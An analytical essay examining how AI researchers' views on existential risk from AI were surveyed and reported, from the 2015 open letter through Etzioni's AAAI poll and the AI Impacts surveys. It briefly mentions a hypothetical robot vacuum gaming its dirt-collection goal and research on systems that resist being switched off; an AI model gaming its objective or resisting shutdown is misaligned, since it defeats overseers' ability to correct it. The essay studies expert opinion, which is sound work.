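The slides contain no figures, so "a good fraction" is one well-placed researcher's impression. The change he described was in how near human-level AI seemed. He saw "no consensus on what should be done" about it, and he remained only modestly worried himself. Later that month, in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he said of an AI takeover that "it's not that big of a worry for us". He thought a few people should try to define the problem and doubted that adding computing power would make a system's abilities explode.

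The conference led to an open letter. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk. The letter, online as Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and mild. Its signatories declared a "broad consensus that AI research is progressing steadily" and that its effect on society was growing, but they claimed no consensus about danger. They recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, adding that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They mentioned "potential pitfalls" but neither extinction nor superintelligence.

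The letter came with a longer document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) first discussed jobs, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, and then how a system can meet its specification and still misbehave. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible could keep dumping its dirt and collecting it again. Only the last part dealt with AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. They asked how to build systems that would not resist being switched off, and they listed an intelligence explosion as a research topic, quoting the 2009 panel's "overall skepticism" about it.

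Russell and colleagues argued that this long-term research was worthwhile even if the chance of building such AI in the foreseeable future was only "non-negligible", just as people insure a house without expecting it to burn down. The comparison leaves out a necessary premise, that such AI might do serious harm. Even with that premise added, someone could accept the argument and still think a catastrophe very unlikely.

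The signatories included AAAI's president, Tom Dietterich, and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Etzioni also signed, as did Hawking, Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. By the time AAAI's magazine printed the letter, again under the title *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), nearly 7,000 people had signed, many of them AAAI fellows, and the count later passed 11,000.

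Signing the letter did not show belief in extinction risk, since someone whose concern was reliable self-driving cars could also sign it honestly. The organisers described its purpose differently. Selman, a contributor to the letter, told Popular Science that it was meant to calm the fear of a takeover and draw attention to nearer problems. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, objected to reporters' almost exclusive focus on superintelligence. But within days Musk gave the institute $10 million for research and spoke of outcomes from which human civilisation might not recover. Popular Science then added a note admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

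### Who the press asked

*Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), which Popular Science published within days of Gates's remarks, draws on four people: LeCun, Bengio, and Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, co-founders of the AI company Vicarious. The writer chose them for their experience with machine learning and not for their published opinions, which is fairer than looking for sceptics. The writer thought the common thread in their answers was time, but the article concluded that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them, "now or in the future". That conclusion doesn't follow, because people who think a danger is distant may still expect to worry about it later. Two weeks earlier, the same magazine had acknowledged that some AI researchers were "extremely concerned", though it put them in "the extreme minority" and gave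 no figure.

Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 panel who had become chief scientist at Baidu, gave the most memorable reply. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, first published by the news site Fusion by late February 2015, he compared preventing evil AI to fighting overpopulation on Mars. He said such AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, but it was too far away for him to know how to work on it productively. He added that most of the people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to "sentience and consciousness". This describes only the views of people Ng knew, and it doesn't address the risk, because an AI could pursue a harmful goal without being conscious. Ng is the article's only interviewee, although it also repeats an earlier remark by Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google.

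*Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, in the March issue of Popular Science, again relied on George, LeCun and Bengio for the claim that few people who worked in AI were particularly worried. The same month, Fortune's *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015) presented reassuring views from five people. Two of them, the economist David Autor and the ethicist Deborah Johnson, were not AI researchers and did not address a loss of control. Autor discussed jobs, and Johnson discussed responsibility for drones. Horvitz did address it, saying he did not think people would lose control of AI, partly because "we will be very proactive" about how it was used. His confidence therefore depended on people taking precautions, which was what the worried side was asking for.

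In May, Ramez Naam asked in a Marginal Revolution post what actual AI researchers thought, and he took his answers from earlier articles. He quoted four researchers and no one who disagreed with them. The remarks by Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, had appeared in Fortune, and Ng's in Fusion.

| Article | People working in AI who played down the danger | Other voices |
|---|---|---|
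| Popular Science, January 2015 | 4: George, Phoenix, LeCun, Bengio | None from AI |
| Splinter, February 2015 | 1: Ng | Hassabis, second-hand and more cautious |
| Popular Science, March 2015 | 3: George, LeCun, Bengio | None from AI |
| Sherman, March 2015 | 3: Hawkins, Horvitz, Littman | An economist and an ethicist |
| Marginal Revolution, May 2015 | 4: Etzioni, Littman, LeCun, Ng | None from AI |

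The five articles contain 15 reassuring contributions from only nine people in AI, at least six of whom had signed the open letter. They may well have spoken for most of their colleagues, as Selman's "us" suggests, but none of the writers had counted how many agreed.

Researchers also had reasons to sound calm in public. Bengio told Popular Science that people in his field worried about fear-mongering because those who believed the claims of extreme danger "might take people like us as targets". LeCun had written in 2013 that hype had killed AI four times in five decades, by raising hopes that led to funding cuts when they were not met. Russell reported that senior researchers who had never expressed concern publicly were privately taking the issue very seriously. Others cannot check his report, but it is a reason not to treat public statements as a full record of what researchers believed.

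### Alexander's list

Later in May, Scott Alexander answered Naam on Slate Star Codex with his own list. He limited it to prestigious people in AI and machine learning, either full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers or well-respected scientists in industry. Each also had to have made several strong statements in support of "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". A researcher who expected powerful AI soon could therefore qualify without fearing it.

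Alexander listed 12 people, including Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who were both dead and so could not show what researchers thought in 2015. Five of the ten living researchers clearly treated advanced AI as a serious danger:

- Russell wrote of "species-ending problems" if machines more capable than people had the wrong goals.
- David McAllester, who had chaired the 2009 subgroup on loss of control, called machines that design better versions of themselves an "incredibly dangerous scenario", although he expected the early stages to be safe.
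- Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, compared a superintelligent machine to absolute power and wrote that careful preparation might avert disaster.
- Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to develop the same potentially dangerous drives.
- Murray Shanahan described both an existential threat and an existential opportunity, according to his publisher's summary of a book that had not yet come out.

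Three others mostly made predictions. Jürgen Schmidhuber expected an intelligence explosion within a few decades if trends continued, and when asked, he called Russell's concerns reasonable. Marcus Hutter thought a technological explosion might come this century and that the value of an individual life could drop suddenly, "with drastic consequences". Andrew Davison expected superhuman AI in perhaps 20 to 30 years and deliberately said little about whether it would be good, except that he was not in the "super-optimistic camp".

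Hans Moravec and Richard Sutton did not fit a list of worried researchers. Moravec welcomed a future in which intelligent robots would be humanity's evolutionary heirs. Alexander quoted Sutton's warning that "superintelligent slaves" would become "superintelligent adversaries", which on its own sounds like fear. But the slides for Sutton's Puerto Rico talk, *Creating Human-level AI*, show that he was arguing against trying to control AI. He recommended sharing power with it, and his first step was "Lose your sense of entitlement". Alexander also quoted his prediction that people would inevitably become less important, but left out this advice. In the summary of a later talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton called AI the inevitable next step in the universe's development and urged people to embrace it with courage and pride.

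Moravec and Sutton both expected something close to people losing control of AI, and they differed from Russell mainly on whether that would be bad. Quoting them shows that serious researchers found such a future plausible, but not that they were worried about it.

The five worried researchers refute the claim that genuine AI researchers were not worried. They don't show how common the worry was, because Alexander had looked for people who held such views, with help from staff at two organisations that shared them. His list, which he called a counter-list, has the same weakness as Naam's. For the field as a whole, he relied on Müller and Bostrom's survey, while noting that people who took human-level AI seriously may have been more likely to reply. An economist later wrote on Econlib that long lists of very smart people on both sides reminded him of debates over the minimum wage, where he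 took such lists to mean that nobody knew enough to say who was right. This worried him more than either list alone would have.

Alexander did not want readers to conclude that the field had split into two camps. He agreed with the two points he thought the sceptics kept making, that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be foolish. In his telling, both sides wanted a few bright people to start preliminary work and nobody to panic, and their remaining disagreement was about when to start preparing. Two days after he replied to a critic in the comments, the Future of Life Institute (2015) republished parts of the post and called it encouraging that there was "less controversy than one might expect".

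This fits LeCun, who wanted precautions even against an unlikely uprising, and Horvitz, who had told NPR that even a small chance of such scenarios justified some effort in advance. It does not fit Ng, who thought work on the problem was unproductive, or Jeff Hawkins, a co-founder of the AI company Numenta, who told Sherman that "There is no existential threat". Etzioni argued that people wrongly equate intelligence with autonomy and assume that a smart computer will create its own goals. Alexander answered that Bostrom's argument was precisely about goals, but he and Etzioni were disagreeing about whether advanced AI would be dangerous, not about when to prepare for it.

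Alexander was also too quick to say that the two sides agreed on when human-level AI would arrive. His best evidence was that Bostrom and Muehlhauser expected it later than the scientists in the survey did. But two people on his own list, Legg and Sutton, gave early dates. Legg expected it in the mid-2020s, and Sutton put the chance at 50 percent by 2040. Ng, by contrast, was talking about hundreds of years. Someone with Ng's dates could reasonably decline to start work that someone with Legg's dates would find urgent.

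### Did the standard of expertise move?

Alexander opened his post by complaining that critics had changed their objection. Around 2007, he wrote, most people told him to come back when anyone believed in AI risk "besides random Internet crackpots". After Gates, Hawking, Musk and hundreds of other intellectuals had expressed concern, critics objected that the believers were "never real experts in the field". If the same people made both objections, they raised the standard after it had been met.

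Alexander gave no evidence that the same people gave both responses. He named nobody who gave the first, and he illustrated the second with articles in Popular Science, Fusion and Marginal Revolution. Nothing he quoted shows that any of those writers had earlier promised to be satisfied with famous supporters. The second demand was also older than his account implies. Years before Hawking's article, Hanson had asked Yudkowsky why world-class AI experts disagreed with him, and Horvitz and Selman had contrasted AI scientists with "futurists and science-fiction authors" in 2009.

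GiveWell comes closest to a documented case of moving the standard, because it first asked for impressive endorsements and later asked about mainstream computer scientists. But it was investigating the claim, not looking for a new reason to dismiss it. A person can reasonably want some sign that an odd idea is serious before reading about it, and better evidence before believing it. Moving the standard is unfair when someone says that meeting a demand would be enough, then replaces the demand once it has been met.

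A commenter called Harald K suggested another reason to discount the list. Harald K wrote that many astrophysicists believe Mars has or once had microbial life, but that people who are optimistic about such things are more likely to become astrophysicists. It would be no more surprising, in Harald K's view, for AI researchers to believe in superintelligence. Another reader treated this objection as the next step in the retreat Alexander had described.

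Alexander replied that nobody could consistently reject AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant. Harald K had come close to doing both, since he had also urged Alexander to build a machine learning model to regain a realistic view. But Alexander's reply only rules out dismissing both groups completely. It doesn't show that the researchers on the list were free of the bias, and a reader could still give both groups' opinions some weight while discounting the researchers' for bias and everyone else's for ignorance.

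How much to discount AI researchers' views should depend on which beliefs draw people into the field. If optimists about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, the field will have too many people who expect AI to succeed and think it worth building. That could help explain why Moravec and Sutton expected so much from it. It explains Russell's fears poorly, because few people would spend a career making a technology work if they already thought it might wipe out humanity.

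## What did the 2016 poll of AAAI fellows show?

Alexander had relied on a survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom for evidence about the field as a whole. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, one of the reassuring experts in Naam's post, tried to refute the survey with his own poll.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes an online questionnaire they sent to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. They chose four groups: attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two linked conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Oxford, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

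Müller and Bostrom asked by what year the chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that matches a typical person in most professions, would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Respondents then estimated how likely it was that, once such AI existed, machines far better than any human in most professions would follow within 30 years. They also gave probabilities adding up to 100 percent for five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

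| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Superintelligence within 30 years after | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 13% | 6% |
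| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% | 13% | 18% |

The dates and the figures for superintelligence are medians, while the figures for the two bad outcomes are averages.

Müller and Bostrom summarised the last two columns as about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. That figure depends heavily on the conference-goers, who supplied 115 of the 170 replies. The most-cited authors gave the two bad outcomes a combined chance of 21 percent. They gave existential catastrophe 8 percent, a third of the figure from people at the AGI conferences. Eight percent is still high for a catastrophe of that size, but an average doesn't show whether most of the 29 were somewhat worried or a few were very worried.

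People worried about AI risk did not always mention how few had answered. Although 71 of the 100 people in this group had not replied, Muehlhauser's World Economic Forum article presented the results as the conclusions of a survey of "the world's top-cited living AI scientists", and went on to say what "AI scientists" expected.

### One question and a headline

In March 2016, AAAI sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows on Etzioni's behalf. According to AI Impacts, it had one question. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41 percent) replied.

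| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

The respondents were eminent. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, names Geoffrey Hinton, Edward Feigenbaum, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig among them.

Etzioni's article appeared in MIT Technology Review that September under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". According to the subtitle, among the people who should really know, "few believe AI is a threat to humanity". By November 2019 the headline had become the milder "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think", which still describes opinions about a threat.

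To get from the poll to that headline, Etzioni added the 54 fellows who said "more than 25 years" to the 20 who said "never", which gives 92.5 percent. He then called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon", an odd cutoff given that people take out mortgages that long. He had no data to support the last step, from "beyond the foreseeable horizon" to "not a threat". The 20 fellows who said "never" had ruled out a threat from superintelligence by implication, but the answers from the other 60 don't show whether they were worried about it.

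A pollster could easily have asked about risk. Müller and Bostrom mention a poll from around 1972 by the AI researcher Donald Michie, who asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

Other writers repeated the mistake, sometimes more crudely. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* answered its own title with "Not much" and cited the poll. KMWorld's *Picked up from the podium*, a trade magazine's conference notes, asked whether intelligent machines would eventually take over the world, replied that AI researchers thought otherwise, and supported this with the percentages for "more than 25 years" and "never". Most of the fellows had said only that superintelligence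 would not come soon, which does not settle what might happen eventually.

Etzioni changed the question when he described the poll the next month. In Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he said he had asked the fellows when a computer system would be "as smart as people are in the broad sense", and used their answers to argue that human-level AI was at least 25 years away. But the fellows had answered a question about machines much smarter than the best human brains. Someone who expected human-level AI in 2035 and superintelligence in 2045 would also have chosen "more than 25 years". Etzioni admitted that the fellows could be wrong, then asked whether people would rather trust those "with their hands on the pulse" or Hollywood, a choice that left out Bostrom, whose survey he was disputing.

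His own opinion was more moderate than his headline. In the same interview he said it was "absolutely" possible that AI could doom humanity over a thousand years or an indefinite future, but he did not want that discussion to distract from jobs and weapons. He told Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI on a scale of 50 or 100 years or more. He told GeekWire that existential risk was "way overblown" and that an asteroid was more likely to destroy life on Earth. These remarks treat the danger as both remote and improbable, which is a respectable position, but the fellows' answers support only the claim that it is remote.

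### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Allan Dafoe and Russell first objected that Etzioni had treated Bostrom's surveys as the foundation of the book *Superintelligence* and left out its actual argument, which did not depend on an early date. Bostrom had written that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was close. They thought the book was influential because it explained why superintelligent AI might do great harm and why people should start work on the problem long before it arrived. A poll about when it would arrive could not refute that.

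They also argued that the subtitle would lead readers to assume that Etzioni had asked experts about a threat to humanity and Bostrom had not, when the reverse was true. Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most-cited researchers, they wrote, and more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. This is their best evidence, but it is weaker than it sounds. Only 29 researchers replied, so "more than half" could be as few as 15 people. The 15 percent also includes outcomes that are merely bad on balance, so a respondent could reach it while giving existential catastrophe no chance.

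Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years," and he complained that Etzioni had counted this as evidence that he saw no threat. The same reasoning would imply that Bostrom saw no threat either, since Bostrom thought the surveys put too little probability on late dates. Both men were worried about AI, so the reasoning was flawed. Dafoe and Russell asked whether people should also ignore climate change because its worst effects are decades away.

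They argued that the poll was consistent with Bostrom's data in any case. More than half of Bostrom's respondents had put even a 50 percent chance of human-level AI over 25 years away, so most experts could be expected to place superintelligence later still. They added, as a taunt, that the same results would have supported the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". That headline is also flawed, because the 60 of 80 fellows who chose an answer that implied superintelligence would come could have expected it without thinking it inevitable.

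Etzioni had also complained that people who predict doom forget the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell compared this to telling nuclear engineers not to study meltdowns because nuclear power might produce cheap electricity. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy just before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction, and they listed Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky as eminent people who had pointed to the risks of AI. All four had died by then, so their names, like those of Turing and Good on Alexander's list, don't show what living researchers thought.

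In a short, friendly response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said Bostrom had accepted an apology by email. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He also repeated that scientists should assess claims about the risk of AI "based on data" and that his article had offered unique data on the topic. He did not answer the charge that none of those data were about risk, and wrote that "time will tell" about the remaining disagreements.

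Waiting until 2041 would show whether superintelligence had arrived before then, but not what the fellows thought about its dangers in 2016. The headline was about their views on those dangers, which one more question in the same email would have revealed. Etzioni later proposed a set of warning signs in another piece for MIT Technology Review. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists them, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that formulate their own learning problems. These are also signs that advanced AI is near, and a person could accept all of them without knowing whether it would be safe.

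### Both surveys on one timeline

A researcher who gave the median answers of Müller and Bostrom's most-cited group would put the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 10 percent by 2024 and 50 percent by 2050. If her estimate rose steadily between those years, it would reach about 36 percent in 2041, 25 years after Etzioni's poll.

Superintelligence has to come after that. She thinks there is an even chance that it would follow within 30 years, but a machine built between 2016 and 2041 would leave at most 25 years for that before 2041. So she would put the chance of superintelligence by 2041 at no more than 0.36 × 0.5, or 18 percent. If Etzioni had asked her, she would have ticked "more than 25 years".

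The same calculation gives at most 21 percent for the Greek association, 23 percent for the philosophy and theory conference, and 46 percent for the AGI conferences. So going by median answers, even the group with the earliest date for an even chance of human-level AI would have picked the option that Etzioni presented as a refutation. The calculation is rough because it treats medians from separate questions as one person's answers. Respondents varied, and some would have chosen an earlier option, as six of the fellows did.

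Suppose the researcher also shares her group's average view of the outcome. She gives a 13 percent chance to a result that is bad on balance and an 8 percent chance to an existential catastrophe. Her views are consistent, yet she would be among the experts who, according to Etzioni's headline, see no threat.

Walsh, who had no stake in the dispute, also thought the two sets of results looked similar if Etzioni's question was roughly equivalent to one about a 90 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence. He warned against concluding much from the similarity, because Etzioni's question was ambiguous and had only four answer options.

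### Where Etzioni had a point

The two surveys do conflict over how many respondents answered "never". A quarter of the fellows chose it, but only 4.1 percent of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said that the chance of high-level machine intelligence would never reach 50 percent. Some of the gap must come from the definitions, because a person can believe that machines will match typical workers and doubt that they will ever far surpass the best human minds. But the gap is wide, and some of it may reflect who replied. Müller and Bostrom's own figures on "never" are hard to reconcile. Nearly 18 percent of their respondents ticked a box saying that no method would ever contribute to such AI, over four times the share who answered "never" for the 50 percent date.

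There were good reasons to doubt Müller and Bostrom's sample. About two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences the two had organised or hosted, and who knew whose survey they were answering. The AGI conference attendees had the highest response rate and made up 42 percent of the sample. Like the people polled at AGI-09, they were likely to expect human-level AI fairly soon.

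Sceptics may also have refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To find out whether others felt the same, they picked 28 people who had not replied and pressed them by personal email, and three then responded. The two from the most-cited group expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their colleagues did. A critic of the survey would have predicted later dates, but two answers are too few to draw a conclusion.

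Etzioni's poll was better on some of these counts. It received answers from 80 senior researchers, a response rate of 41 percent, compared with 29 senior researchers and a rate of 29 percent for Müller and Bostrom. But his question began with Bostrom's name and book, which may have influenced fellows who had firm opinions about either. Müller and Bostrom's survey had the same problem, since its invitation said that the results would appear in Bostrom's book.

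Better evidence for Etzioni's view of the dates came a few months later, in January and February 2017, when Walsh surveyed 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 101 robotics experts, using Müller and Bostrom's definition of high-level machine intelligence. The median AI author expected a 50 percent chance of it by 2061, 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's whole sample and 11 years later than their most-cited group. Walsh also polled readers of The Conversation, a news site with articles by academics, and their median for a 50 percent chance was 2039. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had therefore been closer to these interested members of the public than to the conference authors on that question. Walsh asked about jobs and dates but not about catastrophe, so his results support Etzioni's claim of "not soon" but don't test his claim of "not a threat."

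Etzioni's poll offered so few options that a fellow thinking of 2045 and a fellow thinking of 2400 had to tick the same box. This may have hidden his own best evidence. According to Carmichael's article, many fellows would have answered "several centuries from now" if they could, and BioEdge quotes one who wrote, "Centuries most likely. But not never." If most of the 54 had meant centuries, Etzioni would have had a much stronger case for leaving the problem to later generations.

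### The Stanford report

In the same month that Etzioni's article came out, a 17-member panel that included him and Rodney Brooks released *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), and the press treated its findings as the field's verdict on AI. It was the first report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project that grew out of the 2009 AAAI panel. Eric Horvitz sat on the committee that oversaw the work.

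The panelists wrote that they had found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". They added that nobody had developed machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent, or was likely to in the near future. They considered life in a typical North American city up to 2030 and left out military uses. Within those limits, their statement is a forecast for about 14 years. It gives no probability and leaves open whether AI could become a threat in 2050.

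In the overview, however, they went further, writing that, unlike in films, there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". "On the horizon" fits a report about 2030, but "probably even possible" has no time limit. It also seems to conflict with Etzioni's poll, in which three-quarters of the fellows expected superintelligence at some point, unless the panelists meant only the robots in films. They made the remark while contrasting Hollywood with everyday uses of AI, and may not have weighed it as carefully as the statement about an imminent threat.

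They also warned that if society met AI mainly with fear and suspicion, the resulting missteps could slow its development or drive it underground, and so impede work on making it safe. This is a reason to speak carefully in public, and it may explain some of the report's tone, but it has no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

Digital Trends' *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won't try to kill us* kept the time limit in its first lines, telling readers they could forget about robot attacks "at least anytime soon". A news story on the report, gotcha!'s *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*, quotes several people who disagreed about what it implied. Etzioni said that "the fearmongering is not based on any data". Max Tegmark replied that some AI researchers found the line about superhuman robots too pessimistic about what AI could achieve. Russell accepted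 that there was no imminent threat, but rejected the conclusion "that there is no long-term risk", which he thought the panelists had implied by dismissing people with long-term concerns.

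## How much risk do AI researchers report in the AI Impacts surveys, and can the figures be trusted?

In 2016, the year of Etzioni's poll, AI Impacts began asking AI researchers directly about the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. It repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions, each time under the researcher Katja Grace. When the 2023 results came out in January 2024, headlines reported that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The median respondent did give roughly that answer, but the figure doesn't show how widely respondents disagreed, and the headlines left out part of the question.

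### How the surveys work

AI Impacts chooses whom to survey by where they have published, not by reputation. In 2023 it tried to reach everyone who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in a leading machine learning journal. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names, found working email addresses for 18,459, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent. The 2022 survey covered only two of the conferences and a random half of the researchers who published there. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people for that survey and received 738 responses.

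AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the organisers offered respondents $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, to attract people who had no particular interest in the subject. They first offered the money to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,003, then extended the offer to everyone because the group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate. Also to avoid drawing mainly interested people, the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, although recipients could learn more if they recognised the organisers or followed links to earlier surveys.

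Most respondents see only some of the questions, which are assigned at random. This keeps the survey short and lets the researchers compare wordings, but it has also led readers to think that most people skipped the questions on extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace answers critics of the method, explains that the 2023 survey had two types of question that mentioned extinction. About 97 percent of respondents answered one type and 95 percent the other.

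### What they asked and what researchers answered

One of the two questions went to all respondents. They had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) would exist at some point, then divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, much as Müller and Bostrom's respondents had done. The last three columns of the table show the probabilities they gave the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

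| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | At least 259 | Somewhat above 15% | 5% | – | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 9% | 38% |

A dash marks a figure that Grace and colleagues omit from their comparison of the three years. Not every respondent reached this question, which 559 people answered in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023.

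The other question was more direct and did not tell respondents to assume anything about future AI. It concerned the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person received one of three versions, and Grace and colleagues report these results for 2023:

- **General version:** the probability of "future AI advances causing" this outcome. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, and 47 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent.
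- **Control version:** the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it. The 661 answers had a median of 10 percent and a mean of 19.4 percent, and 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent.
- **100-year version:** the general version with the words "within the next 100 years" added. The 655 answers had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 14.4 percent, and 41 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent.

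In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more, and 59 percent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good one. Most respondents also thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. A researcher can believe that and still see a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, so the same person could have supplied a reassuring quotation in 2015 and a survey answer behind the alarming headlines of 2024.

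AI Impacts also showed respondents a summary of Russell's argument that a highly capable system may give people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54 percent called this problem very important or among the most important in the field. Only 31 percent thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 30 percent thought it less valuable. Alexander had described a similar disagreement in 2015, over when to start work, not whether the problem was real. Safety research in general had stronger support, and the share who wanted society to give it higher priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 70 percent in 2023.

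The results of the 2024 survey took much longer to appear. Grace wrote in October 2025 that they were "coming soon". In late March 2026, people betting on the results in Manifold's prediction market *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) were still waiting, and its creator promised to extend the deadline. The published risk figures therefore end in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

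### Why the median is 5 percent and the mean is 16

The general version has a mean more than three times its median because the highest answers pull the mean up. Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities:

0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent

The fifth and sixth answers are both 5, so the median is 5 percent. The answers add up to 162, so the mean is 16.2 percent. The two highest answers account for 120 of those 162 points. If the most worried researcher changed their answer from 80 to 20, the mean would fall to 10.2 percent and the median would stay at 5 percent.

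The median shows what a typical researcher thinks. The mean is better suited to treating the whole group as one forecaster without discarding the opinions of its most worried members. On the general version of the question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points.

The median also tends to move slowly when opinions change, because so many people choose the same round number. On the five-outcome question in 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave at least 5 percent to the worst outcome and 38 percent gave at least 10. About a fifth therefore answered from 5 to just under 10, and most of these probably wrote 5. The median falls inside that cluster and can stay there while opinions on either side shift. It was 5 percent in both 2016 and 2022, but AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* shows that the share of respondents giving the worst outcome at least a 50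 percent chance, which was 3 percent in 2016, had grown noticeably by 2022. Over the same years, the median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20 to 10 percent.

### Dietterich's refusal

In 2023, AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, who had signed the 2015 open letter while president of AAAI, to take its survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully.

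Grace replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that the subject "should definitely have at least one survey". She has also pointed out that the survey covers many other topics. Half of the 2023 respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction.

Dietterich is right that an assumption in a question can distort the result. Someone who thinks such machines will probably never exist may give a 10 percent chance of disaster if they do, and a newspaper may then report that the person sees a 10 percent chance of disaster. But this problem affects only the five-outcome question. The three extinction questions do not assume that the machines will exist, and their means were higher.

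His complaint about careful analysis is harder to answer, and Grace hardly disputes it. She describes the answers as rough estimates and would rather people respond with more thorough research than act on the exact numbers. She still thinks rough guesses are useful because people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He objected that respondents had to estimate the chance of extinction without being told how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. His description of the questions is fair. The control version gives a broad cause and the general version gives none, so two people who both answer 5 percent may have quite different events in mind.

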